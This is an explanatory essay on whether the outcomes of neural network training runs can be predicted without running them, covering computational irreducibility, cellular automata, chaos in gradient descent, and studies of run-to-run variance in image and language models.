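# Computational irreducibility and run-to-run variance as limits on predicting neural network training

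## Training runs and the claim that only running them reveals the outcome

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the computation that sets them. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, from the initial parameters to a finished model. For the language models behind current chatbots, a run can take weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, so the people paying for it want to predict the result. Some people argue that the only way to learn the outcome of a large run is to carry it out, and that even a far more capable researcher, human or AI, would need about as many experiments as researchers need today.

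If that is right, computing power ("compute") limits how fast automated AI research can go, however many artificial researchers a company can deploy. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) puts it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mainly because of AI's own work, and that no bottleneck was visible so far.

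### How training works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pythia-410M, a model with about 410 million parameters in 24 layers, is a convenient small example because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published the data, settings and intermediate states as well as the final model. They trained it on the Pile, a public collection of English text. It is tiny by the standards of 2026, but it was trained with the same basic procedure as much larger models.

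Training tries to reduce a number, the loss. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, write it in the usual way:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, f_θ is the network with those parameters, x is one of N examples, y is its correct answer, and l is the penalty for that example. In a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to y, and the loss is the average penalty over the N examples. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8.

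The parameters then change in small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\, l\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast the penalty rises as each parameter increases. Subtracting the gradient moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty. Each step uses only a batch B of b examples from the data. For Pythia-410M, a batch was 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the parameters. In this run it peaked at 0.0003 after a short warm-up, then fell gradually to a tenth of that.

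The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formula above is the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent. Biderman and colleagues used Adam, a common refinement that keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to adjust the size of that parameter's step. The learning rate, the optimizer's other settings, the batch size and the number of layers are all hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before the run starts.

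Pythia-410M's training took 143,000 training steps and about 300 billion tokens. The program stored 154 checkpoints, which are saved states from which training can resume. The initial parameters and the order of the data are random. A single number, the seed, fixes both, so a second run with the same seed starts from the same parameters and processes the data in the same order.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient. For Pythia-410M, that gives 6 × 410 million parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Biderman and colleagues report that this took 2,540 chip-hours on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, a little over three days. They decided against repeating their runs with different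 seeds because doing it properly, with 25 seeds, would have cost about 10 million dollars across their range of model sizes, which they called ruinous.

The training described so far is pretraining, the only stage Pythia-410M went through. A chatbot also goes through post-training, which typically uses example conversations and then reinforcement learning, where the updates make answers more probable if they earned a high score. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a small-scale project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers both stages, going from raw text to a model able to hold a simple conversation in four hours on eight rented chips, for about 100 dollars. Nobody needs a theory to predict the outcome of a run that cheap, because they can just try it, so the argument concerns runs that are too expensive to repeat.

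### Five things to predict

"What will this run produce?" is at least five questions, and much of the disagreement about predictability comes from answering one of them with evidence about another. The Pythia example helps separate these questions because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) later repeated the training at five of the smaller sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. In *PolyPythias*, they trained each size nine more times, changing only the seeds, which makes ten runs per size and fifty altogether.

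One simple question is whether a training run will fail. The loss sometimes jumps suddenly during training, which is called a loss spike. If the loss never comes back down, the run has diverged and the compute is wasted. All ten Pythia-410M runs reached the last step, but two (seeds 3 and 4) had loss spikes, and those two were the only outliers in final accuracy among all fifty runs.

The final loss is the most promising thing to forecast because it is a single number averaged over many tokens. Researchers forecast it by fitting formulas called scaling laws to the results of smaller runs.

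A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. Pythia-410M scored 81 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, 52 percent on the easier part of ARC, another science test, and 22 percent on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, where it did no better than guessing. Scores can be erratic, unlike an average over billions of tokens. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, this model scored 57 percent, while the next smaller and next larger models in the series both scored 36.5. The margin of sampling error on that test is about five points either way, too small to explain the gap.

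Two models with equal scores can differ in their particular abilities and behaviors, such as whether they can multiply, which questions they get wrong, whether they lean toward male words, and whether they follow an instruction they ought to refuse. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of ten models that differed only in seed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5, while accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed. Someone who knew one of the models well could therefore have predicted roughly how many questions another would get right, but would have been much less sure which ones.

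The last prediction target is the exact weights, all 410 million of them. Hardly anybody wants this prediction for its own sake, but the most dramatic impossibility claims are about it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram shows small networks that end up with different weights, and a different loss curve, every time he trains them. Someone who had the exact weights in advance could compute the loss, scores and behavior from them, but being unable to predict the weights does not imply being unable to predict the loss. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that, in general, the lack of a computational shortcut for a process rules out only the most precise predictions, not less precise ones.

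### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. No procedure finds a run's outcome for much less computation than the run itself.
2. The outcome depends on details that nobody can know or control in advance.
3. Smaller runs do not show what the large one will do.
4. So better reasoning cannot replace experiments.

Line 4 is the conclusion, though people often assert it without the premises. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes the short version to an imagined skeptic, who says that machine learning is empirical, so you have to run experiments to know what works, and experiments take compute. The essay finds this unconvincing. The three premises are worth stating separately because they are quite different claims, and each could be true of some prediction targets and false of others.

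Premise 1 is that training is computationally irreducible. Wolfram holds that this irreducibility is why training succeeds at all, and why we should not expect a general mathematical science of machine learning. His own demonstrations are more equivocal. In one, he replaced the network with a grid of cells, each following one of two simple rules. He changed one cell's rule at random, kept the change if the total error did not grow, and repeated this 50,000 times. Different sequences of random changes produced different grids, but almost all of them computed the function he wanted. An observer could therefore have predicted success without being able to predict any of the finished grids.

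Forethought credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a toy objection to premise 1, which is that unlimited AI workers could do the network's arithmetic in their heads instead of on chips. This shows that labor can replace hardware in principle, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because the workers still carry out the entire computation, and very slowly. A billion workers, each doing one operation per second, would need about 23,000 years to train Pythia-410M.

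In a more practical test, van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict from summary statistics of the weights which of the ten runs would end with poor scores. The method worked with checkpoints from a whole run but failed with only the early ones. Reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so at most 16 percent of the training could be skipped. We would expect this if premise 1 is true, but the test covered one method and ten runs, only two of which were unusual.

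Premise 2 is about knowledge and control. A researcher can fix the seed, but other details are harder to know and control, such as tiny rounding differences inside the chips. The strongest form of the premise is that even very precise control would not help much, and Ly and Gong provide a striking example. They trained a network with two neurons and four weights from millions of closely spaced starting points and recorded where each run ended. Most runs ended in one of two planes in the space of possible weights, and some diverged to infinity. The starting points for the different endings were interleaved at every magnification. Halving the chance that a small error in the starting point changes the ending would require shrinking the error by almost 24 orders of magnitude.

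In one of the two planes, the two neurons have identical weights, and in the second, each neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's. Reversing the signs of both weights of a neuron leaves this network's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, and it also maps one plane onto the other. So every network in either plane has a twin in the other that computes the same function. The toy model therefore shows that the weights are unpredictable between the planes, but not that the loss is. Divergence is different, because there what can't be predicted is whether the run survives. Ly and Gong observe that performance stays near the optimum from run to run, and they call its combination with unpredictable weights seemingly paradoxical, though it is less so once predicting the weights is separated from predicting the loss.

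Premise 3 is the most important in practice. If small runs reliably predicted large ones, a researcher could learn most of what matters with a small fraction of the compute, even if premises 1 and 2 were true. But small runs are sometimes misleading. One of the five researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard post-training method, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Biderman and colleagues found a link between how often a term occurs in the training data and how accurately the model handles questions involving it, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and only after 65,000 steps. Smaller models largely lacked this link, so someone studying only Pythia-410M would have missed it.

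Other properties carry over well from small models to larger ones. When van der Wal and colleagues tracked how linguistic information builds up inside their models, the curves for different sizes had almost the same shape, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Their largest model was only about thirty times the size of their smallest, a modest range compared with the gap between a cheap experiment and a frontier run. AI companies evidently check whether results from small runs hold at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the cost of testing whether algorithms scale as one reason most of the companies' compute spending goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration that includes models the companies never release.

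Those budgets show how much experimenting today's researchers do, while the conclusion in line 4 is about what better researchers would need. The first three premises do not establish that conclusion, because they concern the outcome of a given run, whereas a research program consists of many runs that somebody has to choose. Even if nobody could predict a run's outcome before it finished, a researcher with better judgment might try fewer bad ideas. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much better judgment would help. One thought that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can get at picking experiments, and that many people are already good at it; others thought the gains could be large.

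How much compute constrains research also depends heavily on premise 3. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that compute may be less of a bottleneck than people think if algorithms that work in small runs easily carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the records of four AI companies to estimate whether research labor can substitute for compute. In their baseline model, it can, but the result changed when they accounted for the growing scale of frontier experiments.

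## Computational irreducibility

The key term in premise 1 comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) noted that anyone who knows the laws a system follows can work out its future by simulating every step. Physicists usually look for a shortcut, such as a formula that gives a planet's position on a future date without simulating the years in between. Wolfram argued that a shortcut like this needs a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. Some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, and he expected that nothing physical is more sophisticated than those. The only way to find out what such a system will do would then be to simulate it or watch it.

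He called this computational irreducibility and suggested that it is common in nature. In his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". At the end of the 1985 paper, he added that simpler computations may still answer some questions about an irreducible system, which is an important qualification for training runs.

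### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, white (0) or black (1), and a rule for computing the next row. A cell's new color depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, and a rule assigns a new color to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

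Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbor if the cell itself and its right neighbor are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. These are the first rows from a single black cell:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
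| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 amounts to adding the two neighbors and keeping only whether the sum is odd. Adding neighbors is also how one builds Pascal's triangle, so Wolfram can give a formula for the cell n places to the right of the center in row t:

$$c(t,n) = \binom{t}{(t+n)/2} \bmod 2$$

This holds when t + n is even, and all other cells are white. Row 4 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Only the two ends are odd, so only the two ends of row 4 are black.

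A binomial coefficient is odd exactly when the lower number, written in binary, has a 1 only where the upper number also has one, so nobody has to calculate the huge numbers in later rows. For example, the cell 48,576 places to the right of the center in row 1,000,000 has the lower number 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. One million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. This method compares twenty binary digits, while simulation would take hundreds of billions of cell updates.

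No such formula is known for Rule 30. If p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells, the new cell is 1 when p + q + r + qr is odd and 0 otherwise. The difficulty comes from the product qr. Without it, the rule would be Rule 150, which ordinary algebra handles completely (Wolfram 2019, *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). Wolfram searched for a shortcut for years, tried statistical tests and neural networks on the center column, and found nothing.

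He then offered 30,000 dollars in prizes for answers to three questions about that column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. Straightforward simulation takes about n². Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the last question is yes. Even if he is right, there could be a method that computes the millionth cell in about a million operations instead of a trillion.

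*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the center column never settles permanently on one color, which excludes the simplest kind of repetition. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts by showing that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to find the nth cell by reading the binary digits of n from the right. Neither result establishes how much computation finding the nth cell requires, so the irreducibility of Rule 30, Wolfram's best-known example, is still a conjecture.

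### Training with and without a formula

Gradient descent also has cases with a formula. Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is λw²/2, where λ says how sharply the loss curve bends. The gradient is λw, so each update multiplies w by the same number:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, w_0$$

With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, w is about 0.000027 after 100 steps. Repeated squaring gives w after 143,000 steps, the number Pythia-410M took, in fewer than 35 multiplications. The formula also shows that w converges to the minimum if ηλ is between 0 and 2. At a learning rate of 2.1, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 100 steps w is almost 14,000 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

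The formula depends on the gradient being proportional to w. Stacking layers destroys that. In about the smallest possible example, a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and training should make the product equal 1. With loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the first weight's update is

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta\,(w_1w_2-1)\,w_2$$

and the second weight's is the same with the weights swapped. Written out in terms of the starting weights, the result is a polynomial of degree 3 after one step, degree 9 after two, and degree 3.5 billion after twenty. A language model has hundreds of millions of weights or more, more complicated functions between the layers, and a fresh batch of data at every step. Nobody knows a formula that skips the steps.

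The two-weight network's final loss and the product of its final weights are still easy to predict without expanding any polynomial. With a small enough learning rate, and from almost any starting point, the product ends at 1 and the loss at zero.

### Chaos, randomness and undecidability

People often confuse irreducibility with other reasons why prediction fails, such as chaos. Chaos makes prediction hard because small errors in the starting point grow exponentially, so a forecaster would need to know the starting point with impossible precision. Wolfram presents irreducibility as more fundamental because it remains even when the forecaster knows the rules and the starting point exactly.

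A process can be chaotic without being irreducible. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part each time. An error of one billionth in the starting value grows to fill the whole range in about thirty steps. Yet the value after t steps is the fractional part of 2ᵗ times the starting value, so anyone who knows the exact starting value can calculate it without working through the earlier steps. The next section covers evidence that training amplifies small differences, but such amplification is not evidence that training is irreducible.

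Computational irreducibility is also different from randomness. Rule 30 involves no chance, and its whole pattern has a very short description, the rule plus one black cell. Wolfram stresses that getting from this description to a particular cell may still take a long computation. A recorded list of coin tosses, by contrast, has no short description, but looking up the thousandth toss takes hardly any computation. The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth is closer to irreducibility. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines it, in simplified form, as the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description.

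A question is undecidable if no algorithm is guaranteed to answer it in every case, however long it runs. Such questions typically concern unlimited time, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. The outcome of a training run with a fixed number of steps is decidable, because completing the run always produces the answer. The objection in premise 1 is about how much computation it takes to get that answer.

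### Exact definitions and proofs

Wolfram's definition is informal. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted one that would support proofs, and found that the literal reading is too strict. If "irreducible" meant that every method had to pass through exactly the same states as the system, very little would qualify, because a program could compute slightly altered states throughout and correct only the last one.

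Their definition therefore allows approximations. As *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) summarizes it, a function f is irreducible if computing f(n) always means following approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates a theorem that follows from this definition, that no program can compute f(n) faster than an efficient one that works through the values in order. It also offers "possible candidates" for irreducible functions.

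Whether a computation can skip intermediate steps and how much computation it takes are separate questions, as the digits of π show. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, but it still takes at least on the order of n operations. The example also shows that the lack of a known shortcut does not prove that none exists.

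Zwirn and Delahaye review two results that make computational irreducibility hard to apply to a single training run. First, the fastest program for any one fixed computation is the one that prints the stored answer, so statements about the fastest possible method make sense only for an infinite family of cases. Second, the linear speed-up theorem shows that a suitably redesigned abstract machine can cut a program's running time by almost any constant factor, which is why the theory ignores such factors. A method that predicted the outcome of training with one percent of the compute would transform AI research, but it would not disprove irreducibility in this sense.

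Mathematicians have proved more about Rule 110 than about Rule 30. Rule 110 is universal, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row. *P-completeness of cellular automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) analyzes how hard it is to find a given cell's color after t steps from a given starting row. Simulation solves this problem in about t² updates, which is polynomial time. The paper proves that every problem solvable in polynomial time translates efficiently into this one. If many processors working in parallel could solve it in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of t, then every polynomial-time problem would allow a similar parallel speedup. Most computer scientists doubt that, although nobody has proved it impossible.

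This is strong evidence against a general formula for Rule 110 like the one for Rule 90. But it is a worst-case result. The proof constructs starting rows that are hard to predict, but does not show how common such rows are. An all-white row, for example, stays white forever under Rule 110, so predicting it takes no work. Wolfram makes the same point about universality, which implies that suitable starting rows exist but does not establish how any particular row behaves. The proof also does not rule out smaller savings, such as cutting t² operations to t.

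Blum and Rivest (1988) proved the best-known hardness theorem for neural networks in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. They showed that, for networks of three neurons whose outputs switch abruptly between two values, deciding whether some choice of weights fits a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. No efficient algorithm can therefore always do it unless P = NP, which few experts believe. The theorem concerns finding the best possible weights, but a researcher planning a run wants to know where one particular procedure will end up, good or bad. Running the procedure always answers that question.

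*On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) comes closer to supporting premise 1. It proves that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network and its initial weights are suitably chosen. Training, like Rule 110, can therefore be set up to carry out very general computations, so a fast formula that predicts every conceivable run is unlikely to exist. But real runs start from random weights and learn from ordinary text, and nobody has designed them to be hard to predict. No one has proved whether this practical kind of training is reducible, so premise 1 rests on an analogy and on the fact that no one has found a shortcut so far.

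### Predicting the large scale without the details

Even if someone proved practical training irreducible, it might still be predictable in the ways that matter. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested the general idea on all 256 elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, used a function to replace each block with a single value that discarded detail, and recorded the pattern only every N steps. This coarse-graining succeeded if the block values followed a rule of their own, so that running the original automaton and then coarse-graining always gave exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

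Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed Rule 128, a very simple rule under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black before. This happens because three adjacent black cells under Rule 146 can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and therefore from nine cells, or three full blocks, three steps earlier. Solid black regions shrink at a steady rate, so someone who cares only about them can ignore the rest of the pattern.

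They managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, all but Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and color reversals. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that they had failed on these sixteen because of limited computing power, and argued that a coarse description becomes almost certain to exist at large enough scales. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to try blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 more coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but left open how to prove that a list of coarse-grainings is complete.

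The 240 rules have simplified versions, but a simplified version can be as hard to predict as the original. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proved irreducible. They reduced it to a trivial rule, but only by using the fact that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. The resulting forecast, that this sequence will not appear after the starting row, is correct but nearly useless. Simplifying Rule 146 gives a much more informative forecast, but nobody has proved that the rule is irreducible.

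In one example, each cell of an automaton holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, yet anyone interested only in the digits can predict them easily. The example is artificial, but it shows that an irreducible system can still have an informative forecast.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's more general point that irreducibility rules out only the most precise predictions seems right, but a less precise prediction may not be useful. In Rule 30, about 50.0025 percent of the first billion cells in the center column are black, so "about half" is an excellent forecast of the total, but it is no better than a coin toss for predicting a particular cell. A model's final loss seems more like the total because it is averaged over very many tokens, while its answer to one question seems more like a single cell. Scaling laws may loosely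 be a coarse-graining of training, but they are fitted to data, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld required their coarse-grained rules to hold exactly.

### Wolfram's claims about machine learning

In his 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram argues that training depends on irreducibility. In his view, training finds some complicated computation that happens to work, rather than building an orderly mechanism, and irreducibility makes so many different computations available that the search rarely gets stuck. He also sees a trade-off, because we cannot guarantee in advance the behavior of a system that makes the fullest use of computation.

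His experiments support the first part better than the rest. In another grid experiment, each cell followed Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that would survive for exactly 50 steps. The same trial-and-error search found many solutions, most of them with no recognizable plan. There was also a simple solution, in which a single well-placed cell followed Rule 146, but the search usually missed it. So the task didn't require the complexity, which came from the way he searched.

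It is harder to accept, as a general claim, that irreducibility lets training succeed. Gradient descent on the one-parameter quadratic has a closed formula, yet it succeeds every time at a suitable learning rate. Wolfram could reply that he means harder tasks, where a search might get stuck, but he does not prove that the processes in his models are irreducible. He says we can expect them to be, because they look complex. That is weak evidence. Rule 146 also looks complex, yet it has a simple large-scale description, although that description may not hold in a grid that mixes Rule 146 with another rule.

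The claim most relevant to automated research is that greater intelligence does not help predict an irreducible process. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that humans and AIs perform computations no more sophisticated than those of the systems they study, so neither can find the outcome of such a process faster than the process itself. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behavior and tested whether it could continue new patterns. Its predictions were generally right in simple regions but only roughly right in complicated ones. Results from one small network cannot establish a limit for all predictors, and rough predictions are often what a researcher needs.

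Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. For example, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) derives limits on how long certain diagonal lines of cells in Rule 30's pattern can go before repeating. Wolfram writes that smooth curves and apparent regularity are routine in large enough machine learning systems, and he gives training curves as an example. He doubts whether such regularities explain how a trained network processes information. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand the network, but people can forecast the final loss without such an explanation as long as the curve stays regular.

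## How small differences grow during training

Premise 2 is that a run's outcome depends on details nobody can know or control in advance. Researchers test this by training two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with a tiny change to one copy, and measuring how far apart they end up. If the gap grows exponentially, training is chaotic.

### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose the two copies start a distance d₀ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance after t steps is roughly

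$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until the gap is about as large as it can get. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Small differences grow if it is positive and shrink if it is negative. The doubling example from the previous section has an exponent of ln 2, about 0.69, because each step doubles the error.

In gradient descent, the exponent depends on how sharply the loss curves. For the one-parameter quadratic in the previous section, each update multiplies the gap between two copies, like w itself, by 1 − ηh, where h now stands for the curvature. The copies therefore approach each other whenever h is between 0 and 2/η. With many parameters, a small gap δ changes in much the same way:

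$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. The gap grows in directions where the curvature is negative, as it is across the top of a ridge, or greater than 2/η.

Real training does enter such regions. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, and found curvature 5 to 14 percent above 2/η in several directions. A single step widens a gap in those directions by 10 to 28 percent. Farid notes that crossing this threshold does not by itself mean the run is diverging, so differences can grow even in a run that is training normally.

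Strictly speaking, a Lyapunov exponent describes the long-run behavior of a fixed rule. But a training run ends, and its update rule changes with the data, the learning rate and the optimizer's running averages, so researchers measure exponents over a limited number of steps. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, used a toy model to show that gradient descent can become chaotic at large enough learning rates. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports positive exponents over a range of learning rates in experiments on pairs of small networks with almost identical starting weights.

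### Changing one bit

The smallest possible change to a network's weights is to flip the last binary digit of one weight. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this change on ResNet-14, a small image-recognition network. They trained the network for 500 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. Then they trained it again with every source of randomness held fixed and one first-layer weight altered by a single bit, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

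The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. The difference then narrowed, and the finished networks scored 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 one-bit changes. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and two networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test pictures on average. Varying every source of randomness at once, including all the starting weights, raised these figures only slightly, to 0.26 points and 10.7 percent. Reducing noise therefore does little to make runs repeatable, because the noise that remains, such as rounding differences in the chips, causes almost as much variation.

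A small language model behaved the same way. After one-bit changes, pairs of models disagreed on 17.7 percent of their predictions, but the loss averaged about 4.32 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0025.

Flipping a bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, changed none of its test predictions, and the whole course of training stayed almost the same. This fits the formula for δ, because the loss of a linear model has no negative curvature. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

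### Which valley a run ends in

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues investigated when during training a small change matters in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025). They trained a similar network, ResNet-20, on the same pictures for 25,000 steps. At a chosen step they copied the network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and continued training both on identical batches. When they left the copy's weights unchanged, the two networks finished exactly the same, so hardware noise could not explain any difference.

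They measured the distance between the two sets of final weights, but distance is a crude measure because very different weights can compute the same function. They also measured the loss barrier. This involves moving in a straight line from one finished network to the other, blending their weights, and recording how far the loss rises above what the two endpoints would lead one to expect:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

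If there is no barrier, the networks are in the same valley of the loss. The two-weight network from the previous section shows that a barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Its loss, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but rises to 0.5 halfway between them, at (0, 0).

Larger networks have many such twins, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as it could, and found that the barrier was no lower. The algorithm may miss the best order, but it does lower barriers between networks that began with different random weights, so they think it unlikely that the two copies were the same network with its neurons shuffled. The copies' later layers also responded differently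 to the same pictures.

At the start of training, a change 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect after about 125 steps, 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10 percent as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. A slower learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network both reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it.

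Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar pattern in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. With changes of size 10⁻⁷, the turning point came after 100 to 500 steps in ResNet-20 and after about 2,500 in VGG-16, a larger image network. Changes made before the turning point led to barriers and different answers, while later ones had much less effect. They also tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly training on one picture affects the output for another. The kernel changed a great deal before the turning point and then stayed within a narrow range, although the network kept learning. The network apparently enters a valley during the early steps and stays inside it for the rest of training.

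Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, which does not fit the textbook picture of chaos. They do not know what sets the actual growth rate. For these networks, extreme sensitivity is better established than chaos in the strict sense. All their ResNets finished with 88 to 90 percent accuracy, whichever valley they were in.

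When Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 epochs identical and allowed randomness only afterwards, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when randomness was allowed from the start. A forecaster therefore cannot count on predicting the rest of a run from its first one percent. This result is compatible with the other two groups' finding, because those groups made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen let new randomness in at every later step. Networks in the same valley can also give different answers to individual questions.

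### Language models

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model by 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 of a 5,000-step training run, then continued training for 200 steps. The altered copy's most likely next token differed from the original's in 35.7 percent of cases, as did 16.2 percent of its benchmark answers. Only 0.8 percent of the texts it generated were the same as the original's.

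Changes at step 4,000 led the copies to disagree about the most likely token in only 1 to 1.5 percent of cases after 1,000 further steps, compared with about 27 percent for changes at step 2,000. In two more runs with other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The sensitive period can therefore come in the middle of a run, which the results for image networks did not suggest. The learning rate explains much of the pattern. Across ten checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between the copies' updates 200 steps later. Language models usually train with a learning rate that falls over most of the run, so this kind of sensitivity should fall too.

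Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, follows a less consistent pattern. Kwok and colleagues found that image networks were more stable the longer their earlier training had lasted. But when they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, the version with the longest pretraining was the least stable on some tasks.

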